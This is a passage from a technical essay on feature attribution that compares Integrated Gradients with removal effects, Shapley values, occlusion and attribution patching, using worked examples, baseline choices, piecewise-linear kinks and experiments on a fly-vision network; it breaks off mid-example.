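The Shapley value is IG applied to an expected output instead of the network. To define this expected output, let each feature $j$ take its actual value with probability $p_j$ and its baseline value otherwise. The expected output is then a multilinear function of the probabilities. The game theorist Guillermo Owen showed that the Shapley value is the average partial derivative of that function as all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1, and *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) uses this result.

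The scores separate when a feature appears with a higher power. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works through $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ with a baseline of zero. At (1, 1), where the output is 2, the numbers are:

| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| IG | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Removal effect | 2 | 1 | 3 |
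| Insertion effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing $x_2^2$ with $x_2$ leaves every removal, insertion and group effect at (1, 1) unchanged, as well as the Shapley value, because these use only the input values 0 and 1, which equal their own squares. But the IG scores change to 3/2 and 1/2. IG depends on how the function behaves between the corners, where these replacement experiments take no measurements, so no formula could recover IG scores from the measured effects alone.

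Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme example, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. IG attributes the entire output of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, while the Shapley value attributes ½ to each. The researchers thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Neither result matches the effects of removing one feature at a time, since setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

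Their practical objections to the Shapley value are more persuasive. With 10,000 pixels there are 10,000! orders, and even one sampled order takes 10,000 calls to the network. The steps also mix pixels from the input and the baseline, and the resulting images may be unlike anything in the training data. But symmetry doesn't favour IG over the Shapley value. As Janzing and colleagues point out, an average over several paths can also treat interchangeable features alike, and the Shapley value is such an average.

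### Removing one pixel and removing twenty

A network with thousands of features has too many interactions to write out, but Ancona and colleagues found an image where they seem to matter. They trained a small image network with smooth (sigmoid) units on MNIST handwritten digits. For one image, apparently of a zero, IG gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, but occluding single pixels did not. They then set pixels to the value zero one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring under each method. The output fell faster at first in occlusion's order, but after about 20 removals it had changed more in IG's order.

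Occlusion leads early partly by definition, because its top pixel is the one whose removal alone lowers the output most. IG's later lead is more informative. Ancona and colleagues suggest that the central pixels matter little individually, but that deleting several together lowers the score. The same redundancy appears in $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, where removing either feature alone has no effect but IG gives each feature ½.

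One image can't establish a rule, so they proposed a property called sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of exactly $n$ features, the scores $a_i$ add up to the effect of removing the set:

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = f(x) - f(x_{S \leftarrow 0})$$

An attribution method satisfies sensitivity-$n$ if the scores of any $n$ features sum to the change in output when those features are removed together. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction, because it scores each feature by removing it alone. IG satisfies completeness, which is sensitivity-$n$ with $n$ equal to the total number of features. A method cannot always satisfy both. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so sensitivity-1 requires scores of 1 and 1. Removing both features also lowers the output by 1, so completeness requires the scores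 to sum to 1.

Ancona and colleagues proved that the attribution methods they compared all satisfy sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model is linear. One of those methods, gradient times input, needs linearity, but an additive model is enough for IG and occlusion.

Ancona and colleagues then measured how close real networks come to satisfying the property. For each input and each $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the measured effects. They averaged the results over a thousand inputs per dataset, with $n$ running from 1 to about 80% of the features. In every experiment, Occlusion's correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. It stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets on simple models, but they recommend IG and similar methods for capturing the joint effects of many features. On a shallow network that classified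 film reviews, all methods agreed and the correlation was near its maximum at almost every $n$, because the network treated each word nearly independently of its context. On Inception V3, a large image network, the gradient methods often got even the sign wrong.

These results fit the theory, but correlation is a lenient measure because it doesn't change when all the scores are too small by the same factor. In a comparison on two language models, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that IG tracked the effects of ablating tokens less well when the correlation included every token, most of which had low scores.

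### Fourteen methods in one scheme

Deng, Zou and colleagues (*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, 2023) derived a rule for smooth functions that includes the equal shares of a multilinear function as a special case. They expand the output around the baseline as a Taylor series, in which each term is a constant times powers of the changes in the features, $(x_j - x'_j)^{\kappa_j}$. They call a term that involves one feature an independent effect and a term that involves several an interaction. They prove that each of fourteen attribution methods computes a weighted sum of these effects, so the methods differ only in their weights.

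IG, the Shapley value and occlusion all give a feature the whole of its independent effects. They treat interactions differently, as in the term $x_1^2x_2x_3^2$ with a baseline of zero:

| Method | Share of an interaction for feature $i$ | Shares of $x_1^2x_2x_3^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | all of it | 1, 1, 1 |
| IG | $\kappa_i$ divided by the sum of the powers | 2/5, 1/5, 2/5 |
| Shapley value | 1 divided by the number of features involved | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

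IG's rule comes from integrating the gradient along the joint path. If the powers in a term sum to $m$, the term's derivative with respect to feature $i$ contains the factor $\kappa_i\,\alpha^{m-1}$ on this path, which integrates to $\kappa_i/m$ from $\alpha = 0$ to $1$.

Deng and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a network that recognises study rooms by computing $3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three present, the output is 5. Removing only the book lowers the output by 5, and removing only the desk or only the lamp lowers it by 2, so the three drops sum to 9. IG attributes 3⅔ to the book and ⅔ each to the desk and the lamp, which sum to 5.

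The paper proposes three principles for a faithful attribution. The scores should cover nearly all the Taylor terms, no feature should receive part of a term it isn't involved in, and the shares of each term should add up to the term. IG and the Shapley value satisfy all three. Occlusion fails the third because it counts an interaction of three features three times. But the third principle is completeness applied term by term, so it isn't independent evidence that complete methods are better. If faithfulness means predicting the effects of single removals, occlusion is perfect, because its scores are those effects.

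Deng and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't assume the principles. On MNIST networks with sigmoid units, they removed square patches and measured how well summed scores predicted the change in output. Methods that met all three principles usually had smaller errors. Because a patch contains many pixels, this result agrees with Ancona and colleagues' advice to use IG for larger groups and doesn't contradict the failure on single pixels. The Taylor argument doesn't cover networks with ReLUs, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, but they offer smooth approximations to such networks as a guide.

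### The dispute over completeness

*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends IG as a "decent attribution method" for the inside of a network. Apollo's researchers wanted a single number for how strongly each activation in one layer influences each activation in a later one. They start from the four conditions that single out path methods, including completeness, and add a fifth, consistency under coordinate transformations. A layer's activations form a vector, which we can describe with different axes. If we rotate the axes so that one points along the vector, that component should receive all the credit and the others, which are zero, should receive none.

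The post sketches a proof that only the straight path always satisfies this condition. For any other permitted path, some function makes the path give credit to a direction in which the activation vector has no component. This rules out the Shapley value, whose paths bend at every step. The argument is a good reason to prefer IG to other path methods if a layer has no natural axes, which the researchers believe is true of hidden layers.

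Removal also meets the fifth condition, so that condition is not a reason to prefer IG. In the rotated coordinates, resetting the one active component to the baseline produces the entire change in output, and resetting the others changes nothing. Removal also assigns zero to features the network ignores, depends only on the network's function, and respects weighted sums of networks. It fails only completeness, so the case for IG over removal depends on whether completeness is worth having.

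A commenter on the forum LessWrong, who claimed no great confidence, wrote that completeness "doesn't seem like a property we need/want" and that no sensible method could deliver it. The commenter also saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. The product of ten features supports this second complaint. IG falls to 0.1 because it averages in the tiny derivatives near the baseline, where the other nine features are almost absent. Removing one feature from the actual input leaves the other nine fully present, so the measured effect doesn't depend on those derivatives.

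The reply in defence of completeness was that it normalises the scores, and that unbounded numbers hardly deserve to be called attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, similarly argue that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. But a removal effect of 2 has a clear meaning without completeness, which is that the output falls by 2 when the feature is removed. Sundararajan and colleagues make the better argument that completeness is clearly desirable when people use the model's output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium. A customer who asks how a 500-dollar premium breaks down needs parts that add up to its difference from some reference premium, but finding out what the premium would be without one risk factor requires a removal effect.

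Other critics reject completeness as a general requirement. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) cites two indices of voting power, only one of which is complete. It also cites an analysis by Philip Straffin in which the right choice between them depends on how statistically independent the inputs are. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes that papers built on axioms usually conclude that only their own method satisfies all of them, but the axioms differ from paper to paper.

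*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) makes the most damaging formal criticism. It proves a limit on methods that, like IG, are complete and treat a feature without interactions as if it stood alone. For a sufficiently rich class of models, using their scores is no more reliable than random guessing for concluding how a person should change their features to get a different decision, or whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore. The three functions at the start of this section are a small example, since they have identical IG scores but removal effects of 1, ½ and 0. The theorem limits what the scores can guarantee across a class of models, so experiments are still needed to measure how well they predict effects in a particular trained network.

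In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter also asked whether IG is just slower than ablation. For a single connection, the answer was yes. For all connections between two layers of $d$ features, the defenders counted $d^2$ forward passes for ablation and $d$ times the number of path points for IG. But ablation needs $d^2$ passes only if one wants each connection's separate effect on the final loss. To measure only how the next layer's activations respond, $d$ passes are enough, because ablating one feature shows the response of all those activations at once.

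Later work from some of the same researchers moved towards ablation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) split a network's weights into components, used gradients to estimate which ones each input needed, and suggested IG as a possible improvement. A few months later, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) stopped using attributions for this, calling them "often poor approximations" of causal importance. They count a set of components as unimportant for an input only if ablating its members by any amount, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.

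This definition doesn't depend on completeness or on removing components one at a time. If two components compute $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, removing either one has no effect but removing both does, so under this definition they can't both count as unimportant. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to a 67-million-parameter language model, using an adversary to search for the most damaging combinations of ablations. The paper still uses gradient attributions to graph how the components influence one another.

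## Matching the baseline and the path to the intervention

The examples so far used the same values as IG's baseline and as the intervention's replacement values. In practice the two often differ. Someone may compute IG from a baseline of zero and then test the scores by replacing features with their averages. Even a linear model can then seem to defeat the method:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$$

At the input (2, 5), with a baseline of zero, IG gives 6 to $x_1$ and 5 to $x_2$. Suppose the features average 1.9 and 1 in the data. Replacing $x_1$ with its average lowers the output by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and replacing $x_2$ lowers it by 4. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders, but both are correct, because IG measures the change from zero and the intervention measures the change to the average. If IG starts from (1.9, 1) instead, its scores are 0.3 and 4, which match the measured effects.

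For any function, we can separate this kind of disagreement from the kind that interactions cause. Let $\Delta_i(v)$ be the effect of replacing feature $i$ with the value $v$. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i - \Delta_i(r_i) = \bigl[\mathrm{IG}_i - \Delta_i(x'_i)\bigr] + \bigl[f(x_{i \leftarrow r_i}) - f(x_{i \leftarrow x'_i})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the previous section's gap between the joint path and the one-feature path. The second is the difference between two measured outputs and contains no attribution. If the baseline and the replacement value differ, a large disagreement may come entirely from the second bracket, so it is not evidence against IG.

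*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear which question the scores are used to answer. The paper also warns about baselines that never occur in reality, such as the average state of a physical system. Matching the baseline to the intervention can improve agreement between the scores and the measured effects, but it does not make an unrealistic baseline valid.

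### Exact interventions that disagree with each other

The replacement value matters just as much inside a network. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) disabled the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of the language model GPT-2 small one at a time. The prompts described one person giving something to another, and the model had to name the recipient. For each of several kinds of replacement, Li and Janson ranked the components by how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. They compared these rankings with the one from counterfactual replacement, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names.

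The effects of setting components to zero had a rank correlation of 0.590 with the effects of counterfactual replacement, compared with 0.825 for setting each component to its average. An attribution that ranked the components perfectly by the effect of zeroing them would therefore reach only 0.590 when tested against counterfactual replacement.

Li and Janson explain the differences by distinguishing deletion, which removes information about the input, from what they call spoofing, which inserts false information or puts the network in a state that never arose in training. A replacement can do both, so they searched for the constant that did the least damage. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the average. Any damage beyond this minimum distorts a measurement of how much useful information a component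 carries, but an attribution meant to predict the effect of setting the component to zero has to include that damage.

### 604 connections in a model of fly vision

Dhawan measured the effect of a mismatch in flyvis, a trained recurrent network that models motion vision in the fruit fly. It has about 45,000 neurons of 64 cell types, and its wiring follows an anatomical map. It was trained to estimate optic flow, the motion in each part of the visual field. All contacts from one cell type to another share a single strength parameter, and I will call each such group of contacts a connection. The network has 604 connections.

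Dhawan used ten of the fifty available trained models and studied two behaviours. In B0, the model receives a moving grating, and the output is the motion it decodes in the true direction. In B1, the grating's contrast inverts at each step, and the output is the decoded motion opposite to the nominal direction. For each connection, Dhawan replaced the current that it carries and recorded the change in output as a fraction of the intact output. There were four kinds of replacement:

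- zero, so that the connection carries nothing
- the held-out mean, the connection's average current over six calibration movies, none of which shows motion in the tested direction
- the counterfactual, the frame-by-frame current from the other behaviour
- the same-stimulus mean, the connection's average current on the movie under test.

This gives 48,320 effects. Dhawan measured each one three times because the graphics processor's arithmetic varied slightly between runs. The 20 most influential connections for each combination of model, behaviour and replacement were the same in all three runs.

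The kinds of replacement agreed much less with each other. On average, the top 20 connections under zero, held-out-mean and counterfactual replacement had only 6.6 in common for B0 and 5.3 for B1.

The same-stimulus mean discards the frame-by-frame signal but still carries information about the movie, because the average current differs from movie to movie. Dhawan showed this by searching for small sets of connections that could reproduce the model's behaviour while all the others carried their same-stimulus means. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. In 13 of the 16, no route led from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so the selected connections can't have been passing on the visual signal, and the information about the movie came from the injected averages. When all other connections carried nothing, no search succeeded with up to 60 connections.

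Dhawan therefore used the held-out mean as the main ground truth. Even these two averages gave different effects, with a rank correlation of 0.785 for B0 and 0.699 for B1.

### Matched and mismatched scores

Dhawan tested IG and attribution patching against these effects. For zero replacement, IG's path scales all 604 connection strengths together from zero to their trained values. For the other replacements, the matched path scales the strengths in the same way while phasing out the replacement currents, so every connection carries its replacement current at the start and its own current at the end.

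Attribution patching uses only the gradient of the intact network. Its matched score for connection $j$ is

$$w_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j} - \langle \nabla_x M,\; r_j \rangle$$

where $M$ is the output, $w_j$ the connection's strength, $x$ the input current to the neurons and $r_j$ the replacement current. The first term estimates what the output loses without the connection's current, and the second estimates what the replacement gives back. If a connection carries nearly the same current on every movie, the two terms almost cancel. A score built for zero replacement has only the first term, so it can be large for a connection whose replacement by a held-out mean changes almost nothing.

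The table gives the results. Spearman is the correlation between the rankings of all 604 connections. AUROC is the probability that a connection from the true top 20 scores higher than one from outside it. Precision is the share of the method's own top 20 that belongs to the true top 20.

| Method | Built for | Tested against | Spearman, B0 | Spearman, B1 | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
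| IG | zero | zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 0.473 |
| IG | zero | held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 0.440 |
| IG | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 0.505 |
| IG | zero | counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 0.453 |
| IG | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 0.490 |
| Attribution patching | zero | zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| Attribution patching | zero | held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
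| Attribution patching | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| Attribution patching | zero | counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 0.480 |
| Attribution patching | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 0.570 |

For held-out-mean replacement, matching raised attribution patching's mean Spearman correlation over the two behaviours from 0.126 to 0.872. A reader who saw only the first number might conclude that gradients are nearly useless for this network. The correlation also rose, from 0.132 to 0.783, when Dhawan compared only connections from the true top 100s, so the improvement was not confined to connections with negligible effects.

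Finding the most influential connections depended much less on matching. AUROC stayed above 0.91 in every row, which surprised Dhawan, who had predicted 0.75 or less on B1 in most of the models. So a mismatched score may be good enough for choosing which connections to test, but its values shouldn't replace the measured effects. Even the best matched score placed only about 13 of the true top 20 in its own top 20.

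The wrong comparison also nearly produced a false finding. Dhawan had predicted that the methods would tend to miss inhibitory connections, which suppress the neurons they reach. With scores computed for a zero baseline and effects measured with same-stimulus means, 56% of IG's misses and 63% of attribution patching's were inhibitory, which seemed to confirm the prediction. With matched scores and held-out means, the shares fell to 44% and 50%, close to the 43–46% share of inhibitory connections in the true top 20s.

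All these results come from one architecture and from simple moving gratings. B1 is a weak output, at about 2% of B0 or less in six of the ten models, so its correlations deserve less weight.

### Why a single gradient beat the path

Attribution patching ranked the effects better than IG in all three matched comparisons, although IG averaged gradients at 20 points. The likely reason is that each intervention changed one connection and left the other 603 intact. Attribution patching uses the gradient of the intact network, which fits that situation, whereas IG takes its gradients from networks in which all 604 connections are weakened or partly replaced at once.

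The error of the single gradient has a simple form. For a smooth function, Taylor's theorem gives

$$(x_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) - \Delta_i = \tfrac12\,(x_i - r_i)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}(\xi)$$

for some point $\xi$ between the original and the altered input. The error depends only on how the output curves as feature $i$ changes alone. IG's error, by contrast, contains a term for the interaction of feature $i$ with every other feature. In a multilinear function, the output is a straight line in each feature separately, so the single gradient is exact. In the product of ten features from the previous section, it gives each feature its full effect of 1, whereas IG gives 0.1.

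The single gradient fails where the output levels off, as in the one-input network of the first section. Dhawan's results suggest that flyvis responds almost linearly to changes in one connection but that its connections interact strongly, although the study did not measure these two properties separately. Numerical integration error is a less likely explanation for IG's lower correlations, because the median completeness residual was about 0.6% of the intact output for held-out means.

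IG did better when the intervention removed many connections together, which resembles IG's path, where many connections are weakened at once. Dhawan kept the highest-scoring connections, set the others to zero and checked whether the model still reproduced the original behaviour on at least six of eight clips. With IG's ranking, this took a median of 320 connections, the same as with a ranking by measured single-connection effects. With attribution patching's ranking, it took all 604.

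### Baselines for images

Researchers had already debated the choice of baseline for image classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in Distill, examined it with the ImageNet classifier Inception V4. IG multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, so any pixel that equals its baseline value scores zero. With a black baseline, IG therefore does not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. Another example in the article is a hypothetical medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level and the baseline are both zero, blood sugar scores zero, although such a level would be fatal.

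With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero. This exactly predicts the effect of painting the pixel black, since nothing changes. Critics call this baseline blindness, but the score is wrong only as a prediction for another replacement value. To predict how a patient's risk would change with normal blood sugar, we should use a normal level as the baseline.

The article tried several alternatives to black, including a blurred copy of the image, random noise and images drawn from the training data. It recommends averaging the scores over many draws when the baseline is random. The matching intervention replaces the feature with values from the same draws and averages the effects. Replacing the feature once with the average value is a different intervention. For example, if $f(x) = x^2$, $x = 0$, and the baseline is equally likely to be −1 or 1, IG gives −1 from either baseline,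 so the averaged score is −1. The average baseline is 0, which gives a score of 0.

To compare the baselines, the article removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and recorded how far the output fell. Baselines from training images and from uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. We would expect this if the test rewards a match between baseline and replacement. The article left to later work the question of whether uniform noise would do better in a test that replaces pixels with uniform noise. A single removal test therefore can't show which baseline is best in general.

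A baseline can also differ from the input in only a few features. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which concerns medical models, defines a "perfect counterfactual baseline" as one that gives a neutral prediction and changes only a minimal set of causally relevant features. IG gives zero attribution to every feature outside that set. If the set contains only one feature, its attribution must equal the effect of replacing it with its baseline value, but this isn't guaranteed for sets of two or more.

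### Paths that are not straight

Other researchers integrate gradients along a different path from baseline to input. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, add the image's broad structure first and its fine detail last. They prove that each stage of an idealised version of this path is the best possible approximation to the image at a given level of complexity. They state that this result justifies how the path is constructed but does not show that the scores are faithful.

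Because of completeness, changing the path between fixed endpoints can only move credit between features. For $x_1x_2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature ½. A path that moves $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second gives $x_1$ its insertion effect, 0, and $x_2$ its removal effect, 1. As the previous section showed, no complete method can give both features their removal effects.

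Several recent methods use image generators to construct their paths. These generators turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Running one backwards from a photograph produces a curved path of intermediate images that ends in a noise image, which serves as the baseline. One reason to use such a path is to avoid the unnatural blends of baseline and photograph on the straight line. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) selects paths by optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution to another most efficiently.

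Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that these methods change the baseline and the path at the same time. They prove that if the transport is exactly optimal for squared distance, every path is a straight line, so any improvement must come from the baseline. Learned generators only approximate such transport, so Kavak and Wachinger also tested the two changes separately, with two generators, three image datasets and two classifiers. They first straightened each generated path while keeping its endpoints. They then shuffled the noise baselines among the images, and finally replaced them with ordinary Gaussian noise, which needs no generator.

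The table gives averages over the six combinations of dataset and classifier. Deletion is the area under the class-probability curve as pixels are removed, highest-scoring first, so lower is better. The correlation is between the summed scores of random feature sets and the drop in output when those sets are replaced.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Correlation for random sets |
|---|---|---|
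| Straight line from black | 0.264 | 0.024 |
| Curved path, flow generator | 0.136 | 0.074 |
| Same endpoints, straightened | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Curved path, diffusion generator | 0.156 | 0.029 |
| Same endpoints, straightened | 0.137 | 0.067 |
| Straight line from one Gaussian baseline | 0.127 | 0.074 |
| Average over 16 Gaussian baselines | 0.090 | 0.207 |

For the diffusion generator, the straightened path did significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons across nine measures, and worse in 3. For the flow generator, the straight path did better in 10 comparisons and the curved path in 13, with no detectable difference in the other 25. Shuffling the baselines among images improved deletion in all 12 settings, so an image did not need its own noise baseline. These comparisons are good evidence that curved paths are not needed, because they change one thing at a time.

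The advantage of Gaussian noise over black is harder to interpret. The tests replace pixels with the dataset's mean colour. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for full brightness, ImageNet's mean lies between −0.19 and −0.03 in the three colour channels. The Gaussian baselines average 0, so they are much closer to the replacement colour than black is, which may explain some of their advantage. Kavak and Wachinger did not include the natural control, a straight line from the mean colour itself, among the methods they compared. The deletion test also tracks the class probability, whereas the attributions explain the logit. The correlations for random sets are low, reaching at most 0.207.

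A fair test for a generated path would replace pixels with the corresponding pixels from that path's noise baseline and record the same output that the scores explain. If the scores are averaged over many noise baselines, the test should average the effects over the same baselines. Even then, scores from a curved path may not match the intervention. A pixel that already equals its baseline value can change along the path and receive a non-zero score, although replacing it has no effect.

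### Effects that spread among the inputs

The interventions on inputs described so far change one input and leave the others alone. In a real system, changing one quantity often changes others. For example, changing the level of a transcription factor, a protein that regulates other genes, can change the activity of those genes. A model may predict a cell's state from one of the regulated genes and ignore the transcription factor. IG then gives the transcription factor a score of zero, which is correct for the model but unhelpful to a biologist who wants to know what to alter in the cell.

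Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, route the path along a causal graph, which the user supplies. The graph has an arrow from each input to the inputs it directly causes. The score of feature $i$ becomes

$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha \;+\; \sum_{j} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

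where the sum runs over the features that $i$ directly causes. In the first term, $\partial x_i/\partial\alpha$ is the part of the feature's movement that its own causes don't explain. The second term credits feature $i$ with the changes it produces in other features. A separate model, fitted to data, estimates how each feature depends on its causes.

The right comparison is an intervention that sets one feature and lets the features it causes respond. Suppose that $f = x_1 + x_2$, that $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and that the two are always equal. At (1, 1), with zero as both baseline and replacement value, the numbers are:

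| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Removal, other input fixed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Removal, effects spread | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Causal Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The causal score matches the spreading effect for $x_1$ but not for $x_2$, which scores zero. Michiels and colleagues regard the zero in a similar example as correct, because $x_2$ contributes nothing beyond what $x_1$ already determines. But setting $x_2$ to zero directly would lower the output by 1. The method is complete, so its scores must sum to 2 and cannot match both effects, which sum to 3.

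Their experiments emphasise the features for which the method should work best. In simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features and known causal mechanisms, they compared the scores with the measured spreading effects. For features without causes of their own, the causal method's rank correlation was nearly perfect, and ordinary IG's was considerably lower. The causal method also did best over all features. Because the explained model was a linear regression, the test shows that the method handles causal links among the inputs, but it does not test how the method handles interactions inside the model.

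Michiels and colleagues describe their method as true to the data rather than to the model, and they advise against using it to debug a model. Occlusion would therefore be an unfair test of it, just as the spreading effect would be an unfair test of ordinary IG. The causal scores became less accurate when the researchers removed or reversed arrows in the graph, but adding false arrows did little harm.

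## When the path crosses a kink

Matching the baseline to the replacement value removes one source of disagreement, but interactions between features remain another. In networks with ReLUs, these interactions come from kinks, which are points where a function is continuous but its gradient jumps. A ReLU has a kink at zero, where its derivative jumps from 0 to 1, and $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has one wherever $x_1 = x_2$. Kinks typically form lines when there are two features and surfaces when there are more.

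In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the surfaces where a ReLU switches on or off divide the possible inputs into regions. Within each region, the output is a linear function of the input, so the gradient is constant, and it is zero if the region is flat. Two kinks close together can form a threshold, where the output stays at one level, rises steeply and then levels off again.

### The gradient on one side

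The gradient at an input describes only the region that contains it, not where that region ends or what lies beyond. An intervention is a finite step, so it can cross into other regions. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1, and resetting $x$ to zero lowers it by 0.1. The gradient is 1, so gradient times input gives 10.1, about a hundred times the measured effect. At $x = 9.9$ gradient times input and the removal effect are both zero. As $x$ passes 10, gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10, while the removal effect rises gradually from 0. With a single feature, IG with a baseline of zero always matches the removal effect. At $x = 10.1$ it gives 0.1 because the derivative is 1 on only the last 1% of the path and zero before that.

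Shrikumar and colleagues saw the same jump in a trained network. They trained it on artificial DNA sequences to detect two motifs, short patterns that particular proteins bind to. Gradient times input jumped once the match to a motif reached a certain strength, then changed little for stronger matches. Scores from IG rose more gradually, as did those from their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. On MNIST digits, however, IG worked about as well as gradient times input for choosing which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. Shrikumar and colleagues took this as a sign that such problems are uncommon on MNIST.

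For a network that is linear within each region, the IG integral becomes a sum. Let $g_{k,i}$ be the derivative with respect to feature $i$ in region $k$, let $\lambda_k$ be the fraction of the joint path that lies in that region, and let $\mu_k$ be the same fraction for the one-feature path. If the replacement value equals the baseline and neither path runs along a kink, then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_k \lambda_k\, g_{k,i} \qquad\qquad \Delta_i = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_k \mu_k\, g_{k,i}$$

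The two formulas use the same gradients with different weights. IG and the removal effect therefore differ only if the two paths have different fractions of their length in regions with different derivatives.

Second derivatives don't reveal this disagreement because they are zero inside every region. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), the gap is ½, but the bound for smooth functions would give a gap of zero if it were computed from second derivatives at points along the path. That bound doesn't apply here because the gradient changes abruptly at the kink. A kink doesn't always cause disagreement, though. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - \tfrac12)$, the position of each kink depends on only one feature, so the function is additive and IG matches removal.

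### A minimum of two features

The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ has a kink along the line $x_1 = x_2$, which explains the earlier example from Sundararajan and colleagues. With the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, although removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. The joint path runs through the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so everywhere after the start $x_1$ is the smaller feature, and the derivative is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

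Removing $x_2$ follows a different path, with $x_1$ fixed at 1. As $x_2$ falls from 3 to 1, the output stays at 1. The path then crosses the kink, and the output falls with $x_2$ to 0.

IG misses the effect of removing $x_2$ because the joint path never crosses the kink. Its score of zero would be correct for a smaller change to $x_2$, since any value of 1 or more leaves the output unchanged. With (0, 2) as both the baseline and the replacement values, IG and removal both give (1, 0).

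A tiny change in the input can also shift the entire IG score from one feature to the other. At (1, 1.01) the scores are (1, 0), and at (1, 0.99) they are (0, 0.99). The removal effects barely change, from (1, 1) to (0.99, 0.99). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists continuity in the input among IG's properties. IG has this property if the gradient is continuous, but not for the minimum. At exactly (1, 1) there is a separate problem, because the whole path lies on the kink, where the gradient is undefined.

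Sundararajan and colleagues call $x_1$ the "critical variable" in this example. Shrikumar and colleagues object that giving one input all the credit hides the relevance of the other. One version of DeepLIFT gives each input half the credit, as the Shapley value does. Both sides have a point, because a slight change to the input affects the output only through $x_1$, but resetting either feature to zero eliminates the output.

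A similar case arose in the DNA experiment, where one of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences that contained both motifs. For this task, IG and gradient times input sometimes gave a motif a total score of zero or less, even though the sequence contained a strong match for it. The version of DeepLIFT that splits the credit corrected this. The researchers compared the scores with the motifs they had planted, not with the effect of deleting them, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the output depended on the motifs that IG missed.

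### A feature that matters only partway along the path

In the previous example, the interventions themselves left room for different answers, because the two separate removal effects summed to 2, while removing both features lowered the output by only 1. IG can also disagree with removal when every such experiment gives the same answer. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\min(1,\; 4x_1 + x_2 - 1)\bigr)$$

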